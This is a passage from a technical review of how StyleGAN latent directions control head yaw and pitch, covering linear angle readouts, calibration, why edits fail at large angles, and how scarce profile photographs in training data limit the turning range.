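Here $w_i$ is the vector for one layer, and the constant $b$ sets the position of the boundary. To find the weights $S_i$, the researchers turned a generated face by moving its code along $n$. They then went back to the original code and let gradient descent adjust the 18 vectors separately until the generator reproduced the turned face. Layers that matter for pose received large gradients, while the others hardly moved. This step needs no measured angles. Finally, a line converts distance into degrees:

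$$\theta = a\,d + c$$

A linear function of distance accounted for 92% of the variation in yaw ($R^2 = 0.92$), slightly more than for the least-squares direction of Zheng and colleagues. With 1,000 labelled photographs to set $a$ and $c$, *LARGE* had an average error of 2.97° on CelebA-HQ, with a standard deviation of 2.76°.

The reference angles came from another program, WHENet, so 2.97° is the average difference from its estimates. WHENet's average error over the three pose angles was larger. The line may therefore match WHENet's estimates more closely than those estimates match the true angles, and a smaller error would not necessarily mean a more accurate estimate of the true yaw.

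The faces were also mostly near frontal. In the 2022 published version of *LARGE*, the yaw axis of the plot has marks only from −40° to 40°. The caption describes the faces as real photographs, but in the first version it describes them as generated. If 2.76° is the standard deviation of the error across photographs, the root-mean-square error is about 4°. With an $R^2$ of 0.92, this gives a rough estimate of 14° for the standard deviation of yaw, which would put most heads within 30° of frontal.

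The same study shows that a classifier can separate left from right accurately without the distance to its boundary being a good predictor of yaw. The researchers trained classifiers on several kinds of input, then tried to predict yaw from the distance to each boundary. The classifiers were 93% accurate with StyleGAN codes, 91% with the features of a network trained on that same left-right task, and 87% with raw pixels. Although these accuracies are fairly close, StyleGAN distances predicted yaw much better than the distances from the other two.

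### Would a curve fit better?

A curved relationship can still give a high $R^2$, so the first version of *LARGE* also compared the line with polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 5, fitted to the same distances and angles. The line was more accurate when there were few labels, but this is weak evidence of linearity because a flexible curve fitted to a few points tends to follow their noise. With 1,000 labels, the degree-5 polynomial was still no more accurate than the line. This is stronger evidence, because 1,000 points are plenty to estimate the polynomial's six coefficients, so it could have followed a substantial bend in the middle of the range.

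The test is much less sensitive to a bend near profile, because average error depends mainly on the most common poses. If heads turned beyond 40° are as rare in CelebA-HQ as in CelebA, an extra 10° of error on each of them would raise the average error by only about 0.45°.

The researchers also took the labelled photographs only from the central 95% of distances, reasoning that codes at the edges are more likely to be outliers. This is sensible for estimating typical portraits, but it leaves out many of the faces that would reveal a bend. When they applied the method to cars, which are often photographed from behind, they discarded every test image with a yaw beyond 90° to either side, so the test covered only half the circle.

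### Calibration from two photographs

Because a line has only two unknowns, two labelled photographs are enough to fix it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one photograph has a distance of −1.5 and a yaw of −11°, and another a distance of 2.5 and a yaw of 25°. Then

$$a = \frac{25 - (-11)}{2.5 - (-1.5)} = 9, \qquad c = 25 - 9 \times 2.5 = 2.5$$

so each unit of distance is worth 9°. A third photograph at distance 1 gets an estimate of 11.5°, and one at distance 4 gets 38.5°.

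The two photographs should be far apart, so that an error in a label has less effect on the estimate. If the 25° label were mistakenly 29°, the slope would become 10 and the estimate at distance 4 would rise to 44°, an error of 5.5°. If the photographs were instead at distances 1 and 1.5, with true yaws of 11.5° and 16°, the same 4° error in the second label would give a slope of 17 and an estimate of 62.5° at distance 4, an error of 24°. *LARGE* therefore recommends spreading the labelled photographs roughly evenly across the central range.

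The formula also gives an angle for distances far outside that range. At distance 10, the original line predicts 92.5°, just past profile, although the two labelled photographs provide no information about heads turned that far.

### Do equal steps give equal turns?

Each photograph gives only one distance and one angle, so the comparisons above show how yaw varies between faces, not how one head turns when steered. A side experiment in *LARGE* comes closer to testing whether equal steps turn a head by equal angles. The researchers moved random codes by amounts $\alpha$ between −9 and 9, which they describe as the widest range without a loss of image quality. They labelled each of the 45,000 faces this produced with the yaw that the fitted line predicts for its $\alpha$, then trained image-recognition networks on these labels.

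The best network estimated yaw in real CelebA-HQ photographs with an average error of 3.23°, slightly worse than the direct method's 2.97°. If equal steps had produced very unequal turns near the frontal view, the network would have learned wrong angles from the labels. The experiment is weak evidence about the outer part of the range, because few test photographs showed heads turned that far.

### From people to dogs and cats

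A yaw readout fitted to human faces can also work on animals. *StyleAlign* fine-tunes a StyleGAN2 human-face generator on pictures of dogs or cats until it generates those instead. To estimate an animal's yaw, the researchers invert its picture into the new generator's W+ space and measure how far the codes for the first four layers lie from the boundary between left-facing and right-facing people. They convert these distances into degrees with the regression fitted to human faces, so they need no pose labels for the animal pictures.

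When the researchers sorted dogs and cats by estimated yaw, the order ran correctly from heads facing one way to heads facing the other, and most angles looked about right. They judged both the order and the angles by eye and did not measure the error in degrees. The human pose direction also turned the dogs, and it changed the viewpoint in a generator retrained on churches. It still worked after two rounds of retraining, from people to dogs and then from dogs to bedrooms.

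*StyleAlign* attributes the transfer to the mapping network, which changes little during the extra training. For 100,000 random inputs $z$, the researchers compared the vector $w$ from the human generator with the one from each retrained generator. The average difference per entry was 0.162 for dogs and 0.172 for cats, but 0.391 for a second human-face generator trained from scratch. The animal generators inherited their pose direction from the original human generator, so the transfer is not evidence that separately trained generators would learn the same one.

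A direction found directly in an animal generator can also sort heads by yaw. *LARGE* sorted cats with a SeFa direction and asked 23 people to compare three orderings of the same ten pictures, for each of three sets. They preferred the SeFa ordering in 67% of the 69 answers, an ordering by a pose estimator trained without labels in 29%, and a random ordering in 4%. For one of the sets, however, 18 of the 23 preferred the estimator's ordering. A correct order also doesn't show that yaw changes linearly with distance, because any steadily increasing relation between the two would produce it.

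### Why small steps look linear

Some linearity is to be expected of any smooth generator. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. For a generator it gives

$$G(w + \alpha n) \approx G(w) + \alpha\, J(w)\, n$$

where the Jacobian $J(w)$ is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each entry of the code. If yaw also varies smoothly with the code, the same expansion gives

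$$\theta(w + \alpha n) \approx \theta(w) + \alpha\, \nabla\theta(w)^\top n$$

where the gradient $\nabla\theta(w)$ points in the direction that increases yaw fastest. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the error shrinks faster than $\alpha$ does. So wherever the gradient is not zero, some direction turns the head, and sufficiently small equal steps produce nearly equal turns. This holds for StyleGAN and for any other smooth generator, however tangled its latent space. It does not determine whether "small" means 2° or 40°.

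The frontal view is a good starting point, probably because of the mirrored training photographs. If left and right turns also mirror each other in W, the average yaw at distance $-d$ is the negative of the average yaw at distance $d$. This symmetry rules out a $d^2$ term, so the first possible departure from a line is a $d^3$ term, which stays small over a greater distance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that

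$$\theta = 9d - 0.05d^3$$

At distance 1, the yaw is 8.95°, compared with 9° on a straight line. At distance 3, it is 25.65° instead of 27°, a gap smaller than the typical error of the estimates in *LARGE*. At distance 6, it is 43.2° instead of 54°. In a collection of mostly frontal portraits, this curve would be hard to distinguish from a straight line.

### Why one direction suits so many faces

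The Taylor expansion allows each code to have a different gradient, so it cannot explain why one direction works for different faces. Zheng and colleagues treat the gradient as constant on empirical grounds, because earlier studies had observed linear encoding in StyleGAN.

A shared direction does not require identical gradients. If $\varphi(w)$ is the angle between the gradient at $w$ and the direction $n$, then moving along $n$ turns the head at the rate

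$$\nabla\theta(w)^\top n = \lVert\nabla\theta(w)\rVert \cos\varphi(w)$$

When the shared direction is 30° from a face's best direction, the head still turns at 87% of the fastest possible rate. At 60° it turns at half that rate, and it turns the wrong way only beyond 90°. One direction can therefore serve many faces whose best directions differ somewhat, although the faces will turn at different speeds. The best directions must still agree to some extent. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.04 in magnitude, so if the best directions had no common tendency, no shared direction would be useful.

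Part of the agreement may come from the mapping network. Karras and colleagues argued that training should straighten W, and Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, measured how consistent W is from place to place. At each code, they calculated the directions in which $w$ varies most when $z$ changes slightly. StyleGAN2's mapping network is piecewise linear, so these directions are constant within small regions of Z and can change between regions. The researchers then compared the subspaces that the leading directions span at different codes, using

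$$d_{\text{geo}} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are here the angles between two $k$-dimensional subspaces, not yaw.

The subspaces at two random codes differed much more than those at two neighbouring codes, but less than two subspaces chosen at random. W is therefore warped, but its local directions still share some orientation. Choi and colleagues conclude that directions meant to work everywhere can have only limited success. GANSpace's global axes were closer to the local directions than the local directions at two random codes were to each other, which is expected if a global direction is roughly an average of the local ones.

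Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, turned this idea into a method. A Fréchet mean extends the ordinary average to objects such as subspaces, by choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others:

$$\mu = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_i d(\mu, x_i)^2$$

The method first averages the local subspaces, then the local directions within the resulting subspace. The researchers report that the averaged directions separate attributes better than those of GANSpace and SeFa, which supports the view that a good global direction summarises many local ones. However, an average is useful only if the local directions are similar enough. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) proposes checking this in advance with a score that compares variation between random codes with variation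 between neighbouring ones.

Another possible reason is that only a few directions have much effect on the image. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, found that equal steps in different latent directions changed the image by very different amounts. Head direction and pose were among the changes they saw along individual axes. If only a few directions can turn a head, the best directions for two faces are more likely to be similar. The influential directions would also have to be similar at different latent codes. They might be, because the generator's first linear step, which SeFa analyzes, uses the same weights for every face.

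The measurements of warping cover many directions, and the accuracy of InterFaceGAN's pose boundary suggests that pose may be more consistent than most. But warping can matter more over a long move, because the gradient at the end can differ considerably from the gradient at the start.

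## What goes wrong as the angle grows

A pose direction can fail in four ways when the latent code moves far along it. The head may stop turning while the code keeps moving, the face may become another person's, other attributes may change along with the pose, or the image may stop looking like a face. Several of these can happen at once, but they need separate measurements because a head that stalls at 40° with its features intact is a different problem from one that reaches 80° but looks like another person.

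### The head stops turning

To detect a stall, one moves a code in equal steps, draws a face at each step, and plots its measured yaw against the distance $\alpha$. The slope between neighbouring steps of size $\delta$ is

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\theta(w + (\alpha + \delta)n) - \theta(w + \alpha n)}{\delta}$$

in degrees per unit of distance. When it falls to about zero, the head has stalled. Each face needs its own curve. If half the heads stop abruptly at 30° and the other half at 60°, the average levels off at 45°, where no head actually stopped.

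The main studies of long pose edits provide pictures instead of such curves, so it's hard to say at what angle a typical head stalls. In *Hijack-GAN*, Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020) ran a related test on other attributes, but not on pose. They compared the change in an attribute score that a constant direction predicts for each step with the actual change, and expected the predictions to worsen with distance from the starting code. For eyeglasses, the error rose from 1.8 within one unit of the start to 3.6 between two and three units, but was only 1.5 beyond three units. For gender, it fell steadily from 5.7 to 0.9. These results don't support a simple rule that linear predictions get worse with distance.

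A yaw curve can also look normal when the head isn't really rotating. In *A 3D GAN for Improved Large-pose Facial Recognition*, Marriott, Romdhani and Chen (2020) argue that a generator like StyleGAN only combines flat image features, so a straight path through its latent space tends to produce "lazy" two-dimensional transformations, which morph one shape into another instead of rotating a solid head.

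Such an imitation could look right at small angles because its error there is small. If the tip of the nose lies at a distance $r$ from the vertical axis of the head, a turn of $\theta$ seen from far away shifts it sideways by $r \sin\theta$. A flat transformation that matches the initial rate of this shift and keeps it constant moves the nose by $r\theta$, with $\theta$ in radians. This is only 5% too far at 30°, but 21% too far at 60° and 57% at 90°. Sliding features across a picture also doesn't hide the far eye behind the nose, as a large turn of a real head would.

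Marriott and colleagues offer this argument as a reason for building a three-dimensional head model into their own generator, not as a measurement of StyleGAN. They add that a generator may be unable to produce the same face at a different pose. In that case, no straight or curved path through the latent space would help.

Wang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.50 between StyleGAN's yaw direction and the direction that moves the nose within the picture. By comparison, the directions for mouth position and gender had a cosine of 0.035. Some overlap between nose position and yaw is unavoidable, since turning a head moves the nose. But an estimator that works from landmarks would register a sideways shift of the nose as yaw even if the head did not turn.

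How far a head turns can also depend on which of several similar directions one picks. The 2022 paper *Injecting 3D Perception of Controllable NeRF-GAN into StyleGAN for Editable Portrait Image Synthesis* describes two learned directions that both control yaw. They have almost the same effect in small turns, but one contributes more to large turns, so testing only near the frontal view could not have revealed the difference.

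### The person changes

Identity drift occurs when an edit meant to change only the pose also turns the face into a different person's. The best-known example is the distance effect, which Shen and colleagues illustrated with gender edits in Progressive GAN. As they moved the code further from the boundary, the face gradually approached an extreme image, which they generated by using the direction $n$ itself as the code.

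This endpoint is the same for every starting face, because a long enough move outweighs the original code. In Z, a random code has a length of about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, and the codes of two random people are nearly perpendicular. After both move by $\alpha$ along $n$, the cosine between them is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{512 + \alpha^2}$$

which is 0.05 at $\alpha = 5$, 0.16 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.83 at $\alpha = 50$. The shared endpoint therefore explains why very long moves make everyone look alike. It doesn't explain drift over the first few units, which needs another cause, such as a pose direction that also alters facial features.

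Shen and colleagues' pose results don't fit their conclusion that W preserves identity best. Moving from StyleGAN's Z to W reduced the recognition distance between original and edited faces for smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses, but raised it from 0.41 to 0.46 for pose. In W, pose edits produced the largest distance of the five attributes, ahead of gender at 0.40, even though they barely changed the other attribute scores. The edits in W may have turned heads further, or the recognition network may have been reacting to the turn itself.

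Haas, Graßhof and Brandt (2022), in *Controllable GAN Synthesis Using Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion*, compared a straight edit with a curved one. They trained a network to predict a list $q$ of rotation, camera and shape values from a StyleGAN code. To reach a target $q$ from a face with code $w_0$ and values $q_0$, the straight edit uses

$$w = w_0 + J^{\dagger}(q - q_0)$$

where $J$ describes how the predicted values change with the code near $w_0$, and $J^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse. The curved edit adjusts the code repeatedly by gradient descent. In the example pictures, the straight edit changed mainly the pose but did not preserve identity well. The curved edit did better, and a penalty on changes in identity improved it substantially. This is a visual comparison, with no measured angles. In another set of pictures, their method preserved identity during yaw edits about as well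 as InterFaceGAN and GANSpace.

An identity score means little unless it is reported with the achieved angle. In their results for 1,000 StyleGAN2 faces, the identity loss after straight edits was 0.39 in Z, 0.32 in W and 0.08 in W+. But the gap between the requested facial landmarks and those in the edited picture was 0.81 in both Z and W, and 1.40 in W+. Faces in W+ stayed recognisable at least partly because the edits achieved less of the requested change.

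### Recognition scores also fall with pose

Identity measurements usually rely on a face recognition network such as ArcFace or AdaFace, which converts each face into a vector called an embedding. For embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$, the similarity is

$$\cos(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1^\top e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

Two photographs of one person can score low on identity similarity because the head has turned. *DirectSwap* (2025), a study of replacing heads in video, shows this in real footage with no generator involved. Two frames of the same person could score about as low as frames of different people when one had a large pitch and the other was nearly frontal. Matching the pose restored a clear gap between same-person and different-person scores. The study shows this only through examples, so it doesn't provide a general correction for each angle.

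Some recent work now reports identity by angle. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) grouped frames from four video generators into 30° intervals of yaw and compared them with a reference picture of the person. These generators use diffusion rather than latent pose directions, but the measurement problem is the same. The table gives the ArcFace similarities, averaged here over left and right turns:

| Generator | Yaw 0–30° | Yaw 30–60° | Yaw 60–90° | Loss from first to last |
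|---|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 52% |
| Phantom | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48% |
| MAGREF | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 50% |
| FaithfulFaces | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 28% |

The comparison helps separate identity drift from the effect of the turn on the score. If turning alone halved the score of a perfectly preserved face, FaithfulFaces could hardly have lost only 28%. So much of the loss in the other three probably comes from a real change in the face. The averages may also understate the loss, because they include only frames in which a detector found a face.

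*DirectSwap* avoids the mismatch in pose by comparing each generated frame with a real frame of the target person in the same pose. Scores still fell on clips with at least one frame beyond 30° of yaw or 25° of pitch, from 0.78 to 0.68 for the study's own method and from 0.68 to 0.57 for VACE. Comparing a turned face with a frontal one can't explain these drops, but recognition networks may be less reliable when both faces are turned. A similarity score for the whole head, which also reflects hair and head shape, stayed at 0.90 for the study's method.

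Another correction is to expect less similarity at larger angles. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a study of transferring one person's identity to another's performance, does this when selecting benchmark photographs. It requires each photograph to have an AdaFace similarity of at least 0.75 to the average of the person's frontal photographs, but scales this threshold by yaw. The equivalent for latent edits would be to measure how similar real people's frontal and turned photographs are at each angle, then count only the additional loss of similarity as identity drift.

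There is some evidence that latent directions cause additional loss of identity. *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?* (2020) recovered a three-dimensional face from a GAN's images and rotated it. Measured by ArcFace, these rotations preserved identity significantly better than those made with GANSpace and SeFa, in which identity tended to drift. If the rotations were equally large, ArcFace's sensitivity to pose can't explain the difference.

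### Other attributes change with the pose

The usual way to detect unwanted changes is to run attribute classifiers on the face before and after the edit, but these classifiers detect only the attributes they were trained on. None of the five scores Shen and colleagues used could detect the shift in skin colour they noticed during long pose edits in Z. Their evidence for that shift is a series of pictures of one person. Near the boundary, edits in Z and W gave similar results.

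Classifiers also become less reliable as the head turns towards profile. The turn hides half of a smile and one lens of a pair of glasses, so a classifier's score can change even though the attribute has not. Classifiers trained on CelebA also had few such views in their training data.

In *ReDirTrans*, Jin, Wang and colleagues turned heads by random angles of up to 18° and measured how much the gaze direction also moved. Their method, which applies rotation matrices to a learned code for pose, disturbed the gaze by 2.16°. VecGAN, an editor that moves features along one global direction, disturbed it by 2.21°. For these small turns, a straight direction therefore disturbed the gaze almost as little as an explicit rotation. The test used small images and a purpose-trained network instead of StyleGAN, so it can't show whether StyleGAN's directions would do as well.

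Large poses also interfere with edits to other attributes. In *My Emotion on your face*, He and McGough (2025) note that methods for keeping attributes separate perform worse when the original head has an extreme orientation, though they give no angle at which this begins. They consider such entanglement unsolved for both linear and non-linear editing. In *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* (2020), for example, an edit meant to make a person in side profile thinner deformed the face. The paper attributes this to StyleGAN's limited ability to generalise beyond frontal and three-quarter views. The edit wasn't meant to turn the head, so a poor pose direction can't be responsible.

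### The image stops looking like a face

Researchers usually measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A recognition network for general images converts real and generated pictures into features. If the features have means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

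Wang and colleagues measured an FID of 11.14 for unedited StyleGAN faces. InterFaceGAN's attribute edits raised it to 26.70, or to 21.46 when the edits tried to hold other attributes fixed. Wang and colleagues' own method, which recalculates the direction at every step, raised it to 23.79 and 14.90 respectively. Steering can therefore damage image quality considerably, but these figures do not separate pose edits from edits to other attributes.

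A set of flawless profile faces would have a poor FID score against mostly frontal photographs, because its features would have a different mean. Comparing edited profiles with real profile photographs would be fairer. FID also describes a whole set of pictures, so it can't be used to find the step at which one face breaks up.

For pose itself, Wang and colleagues relied on pictures. They trained a second network to predict yaw and pitch from codes in Z, then used its gradient to choose each step. To turn the head without changing pitch or four other attributes, they looked for the direction $n$ that

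$$\text{maximises } J_{\text{yaw}}^\top n \quad \text{subject to } An = 0$$

where $J_{\text{yaw}}$ is the gradient of yaw and the rows of $A$ are the gradients of everything to hold fixed. The process took 1,000 steps of size 0.01, so the whole path was about 10 units long. Yaw and pitch changed smoothly, but "artifacts or undesired changes" appeared beyond certain angles, which the study does not specify.

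The failure occurred even though the method could bend its path by updating its direction a thousand times, so following a fixed straight line can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method can reach arbitrary poses only if those poses are feasible in the generator's training data.

Large turns evidently do not ruin every face. Shen and colleagues reported that Progressive GAN could "hallucinate" profile faces despite having few extreme poses in its training set. They also showed high-quality profile faces from StyleGAN, which they said were beyond Progressive GAN's ability and attributed to the more diverse photographs in FFHQ. They gave no yaw for these faces, so "profile" could mean well short of 90°. *Injecting 3D Perception* also reports some plausible images when the requested pose was beyond the intended range. These few good examples don't show how often large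 turns succeed.

### Pitch

Pitch edits appear to have a narrower useful range than yaw edits. In *GAN-Control*, Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ with a separate part of the latent code for pose, which an encoder sets from the requested angles. Their main examples of pose control run from −35° to 35° in yaw but only from −15° to 10° in pitch. In their failure examples, images deteriorate at a pitch of 45° in either direction, which they attribute to the range of poses in FFHQ. The choice of examples is weak evidence for the size of the difference, since the study doesn't measure quality at each angle.

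The up and down directions can also have different limits, because a mirror image doesn't turn a raised head into a lowered one. For example, Shoshan and colleagues trained a similar generator on 5,239 pictures of dogs. People rarely photograph dogs from below, and the generator could not produce the pitch that corresponds to that view.

Changing the pitch also changed the dog's identity and sometimes, apparently, its breed. One explanation they suggest is that people photograph small dogs at face level and large dogs from above, so pitch and breed are correlated in the training set. Another is that their dog recognition network was too weak to keep identity fixed during training. The same kind of correlation could affect pitch in human portraits, but this experiment doesn't test that.

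Wang and colleagues also changed the pitch of human heads smoothly, again with artefacts at larger angles, which they did not specify. Such edits are difficult to measure because pitch estimates become unstable near profile, and *DirectSwap* shows that recognition scores can fail when pitch differs greatly, even for real people. An edit that combines strong yaw with strong pitch is therefore especially hard to judge.

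### Stated angular limits

The studies give few limits in degrees, and their criteria differ. Some of the angles below are ones at which the output visibly fails, while others are just the largest angles in a set of examples.

| Study | Model and data | Method | Yaw | Pitch | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Progressive GAN, CelebA-HQ; StyleGAN, FFHQ | One straight direction | "Profile", no angle | No pitch edit | Plausible pictures |
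| Haas and colleagues | StyleGAN2, FFHQ | Straight edit from each starting code | No angle | No angle | Identity, judged by eye |
| Bounareli and colleagues | StyleGAN fine-tuned on VoxCeleb | Trained linear matrix | "Extreme", no angle | "Extreme", no angle | Visible artefacts |
| Wang and colleagues | Generators trained on CelebA-HQ | Direction recalculated at each step | "Certain degrees", no figure | "Certain degrees", no figure | Visible artefacts |
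| Shoshan and colleagues | StyleGAN2, FFHQ | Learned pose encoder | Worse below −45° | Worse at ±45° | Visible artefacts |
| Jin and colleagues | StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ photographs | Rotation of a learned pose code | Examples up to 30° | Examples up to 30° | No failure limit given |

None of the three linear methods in the table has a reported limit in degrees. The figures of 30° and 45° come from methods that learn a more flexible relation between pose and latent code, so they aren't measured limits for a fixed direction. The limit of nine units either way in *LARGE* does apply to a fixed direction, but converting it to degrees requires a yaw curve that is accurate to the ends of the range.

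## Too few profile faces in the training data

The first possible cause is a shortage of profile faces in the training data. If few photographs show profiles, the discriminator has few real examples against which to judge generated ones. The generator also has to produce each pose about as often as it appears in the photographs, so few random codes lead to a profile and the generator gets little training on them.

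If the shortage of profile faces causes the limited range, adding profiles to the training data should extend the range of a pose direction. Generators trained on the same photographs should also do badly at large angles, even if they turn heads without using a pose direction.

### Why profiles are scarce

CelebA's photographs cluster around the frontal view. *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* reports that over 40% of them have a yaw within 10° of frontal, while 4.48% have a yaw beyond 40°. It concludes that rotations usually have to stay within about 30° to either side, where there are enough images, and its own edits with a diffusion model covered that range. *PanoHead* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a somewhat wider range for FFHQ, whose faces mainly have a yaw of up to 60° to either side.

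People usually face the camera for a portrait, and face-detection software filters out many of the profile photos that do exist. The faces in FFHQ were cropped from Flickr photos with Dlib, a popular face detector. *LPFF* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dlib can hardly detect large-pose faces, so even a sharp profile portrait on Flickr was unlikely to enter FFHQ.

Wu and colleagues built LPFF, a dataset of large-pose faces, from 155,720 Flickr pictures. They used a second detector to find faces that Dlib missed and ended up with 506,262 aligned faces, since many pictures show several people. They counted a face as large-pose if its combination of yaw and pitch was rare in FFHQ, rather than setting a fixed threshold in degrees. Of the aligned faces, 208,543 (41%) were large-pose, so turned heads are common in photographs. But only 19,590 of these, fewer than one in ten, remained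 after the researchers removed low-resolution and blurry images and faces whose camera angle the software had misjudged.

### How rare a profile is for a Gaussian code

A simple model shows how quickly the examples run out. Suppose that yaw depends on a single Gaussian number $t$ with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a code's position along a pose direction in Z, and that the relation is a straight line:

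$$\theta = s\,t$$

If the generator reproduces CelebA's poses, 4.48% of random codes must give a yaw beyond 40°. A Gaussian variable lies more than 2.01 standard deviations from its mean 4.48% of the time, so

$$s = \frac{40°}{2.01} \approx 20°$$

and each unit of $t$ turns the head by about 20°. The rest follows from the Gaussian distribution:

| Yaw beyond | Distance in standard deviations | Share of random codes | Expected number among CelebA's 202,599 images |
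|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 2 | 4.5% | About 9,100 |
| 60° | 3 | 0.27% | About 550 |
| 90° | 4.5 | 0.0007% | About 1 |

From ten million random codes, such a generator would produce about 70 heads turned past profile, and the discriminator would have roughly one photograph to evaluate them against.

The model assumes that yaw in the photographs follows a Gaussian distribution. *pi-GAN* (2020), an early three-dimensional face generator, approximated CelebA's camera poses with a Gaussian, and the middle of the distribution fits reasonably well. A standard deviation of 20° would put 38% of the images within 10° of frontal, close to the measured figure. The fit may be worse in the tails, where pose estimates are also least reliable. The model also assumes that yaw stays linear in the code at every angle, which is in doubt.

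CelebA-HQ appears to be narrower still. *Taking Control of Intra-class Variation in Conditional GANs Under Weak Supervision* (2018) reports a mean yaw of −1.3° and a spread of 11.5°, apparently a standard deviation. If so, a yaw of 60° is more than 5 standard deviations from the mean, and 90° is almost 8. The spread in pitch is only 8.4°, which may be one reason pitch edits fail sooner than yaw edits.

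Missing profiles can also bend the relation between code and angle. Suppose that the photographs follow the same Gaussian distribution, but a face detector has removed every head beyond 60°. If yaw still increases steadily with $t$, a generator that reproduces the remaining photographs perfectly must satisfy

$$F(\theta(t)) = \Phi(t)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of random codes below $t$, and $F(\theta)$ is the share of photographs with a yaw below $\theta$. Solving for $\theta$ gives about 20° at $t=1$, 40° at $t=2$, 56° at $t=3$ and 60° at $t=4$. The head turns at an almost constant rate up to 40°, then slows and stalls at the edge of the data support.

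So for this generator, a stall would be the correct result rather than a defect in training, because any further turn would produce a view that the photographs lack. This argument applies to codes in Z, whose distribution is fixed. But an edit in W can leave the region that the mapping network reaches, and the training objective doesn't determine what the image will look like there.

### Steering range and variety in the data

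The best statistical evidence for a link between data and steering range comes from objects other than faces. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied BigGAN, a generator that draws pictures of 1,000 kinds of object and animal from ImageNet. They looked for a direction $w$ that imitates a simple edit, such as zooming in or shifting the picture sideways:

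$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha w),\ \text{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\big]$$

Here $\text{edit}(G(z),\alpha)$ is the generated image after ordinary image software zooms or shifts it by an amount set by $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two images. The method needs no labels because the software produces the target image.

These directions failed in the same two ways as pose directions, with the picture either ceasing to change or becoming unrealistic. A Persian cat grew as the code moved along the zoom direction, then stayed the same size however much farther the code moved. Zooming out made the cat look unnatural, and beyond some point it stopped shrinking. For shifts and zooms, Jahanian and colleagues also measured the perceptual difference between pictures at successive steps. This difference fell as the code moved farther,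 which is direct evidence of a stall. FID rose sharply for vertical shifts beyond 150 pixels and for zooms beyond a factor of eight.

To test whether the training photographs set these limits, the researchers compared 100 kinds of object. For each kind $k$, they moved codes as far as possible in both directions while keeping the pictures reasonably realistic, then calculated the difference between the two average results:

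$$\Delta\mu_k = \mu_{k,\,+\alpha^*} - \mu_{k,\,-\alpha^*}$$

For zoom, $\mu$ is the average size of the object in the picture. They compared the range of $\mu$ in generated images with its standard deviation in ImageNet's photographs. The generated size could change a lot for laptops, which appear at many sizes in ImageNet, but only a little for robins, which appear at similar sizes.

Across the 100 kinds of object, those with more varied photographs tended to have a greater steering range. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical shifts, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal shifts, and none of these is plausibly due to chance. Variety accounts for about 35% of the differences in range for brightness (the square of the correlation), and only 8% to 15% for the other three edits. Noise in the measurements probably lowers these figures, but most of the differences between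 kinds of object remain unexplained. The same pattern appeared when a neural network chose the path instead of a straight line.

Of the edits Jahanian and colleagues tried, rotating a pizza within the picture was the most similar to turning a head, but they could not do it however far they moved in latent space. A shortage of examples seems an unlikely explanation, because a round pizza has no right way up and photographs presumably show the toppings at every angle. Perhaps the generator had no consistent direction for rotation because pizzas have no standard orientation. Heads differ in this respect because their left and right are well defined.

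A lack of training examples doesn't always prevent an edit. Researchers could turn StyleGAN's faces green, although no green faces occur naturally in its training set. But a colour change can leave the shape of the face alone, while a turn to profile has to reveal an ear and hide an eye. StyleGAN also failed to preserve the exact shape of objects during zooms and shifts. Going beyond the training photographs is probably harder for changes in geometry than for changes in colour.

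Jahanian and colleagues then changed the training data, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They trained small generators on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with and without zoomed, shifted or rotated copies of the digits. Without the copies, long moves made digits patchy and sometimes turned one digit into another. Adding the copies preserved the digits' structure and brought the results closer to the target picture. Training the generator and the direction together reduced the error further. None of this worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where joint training did worst.

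This remedy doesn't work the same way for yaw. Rotating a flat image, as software can do with a picture of a digit, doesn't reveal the side of a face that the camera didn't record. Mirroring swaps left and right but doesn't produce larger angles. Adding more profiles to the training set requires new photographs, or synthetic ones from a model that can already generate profiles.

### Adding 19,590 large-pose portraits

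Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test on faces. They compared three StyleGAN2-ada models, which use a version of StyleGAN2 designed for smaller training sets. They trained the first on FFHQ alone and the second on FFHQ and LPFF together, about 90,000 photographs, 22% of them from LPFF. The third was the second model trained further on a rebalanced set that repeated photographs with rare poses up to six times.

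Wu and colleagues then used InterFaceGAN's method to find a yaw direction in each of the three models, and moved random latent codes the same distance along it. The model trained only on FFHQ produced intended side views that no longer resembled human faces, while both models whose training included LPFF produced plausible large-pose portraits. Because the editing method was the same for all three, the training photographs are the most likely cause of the improvement.

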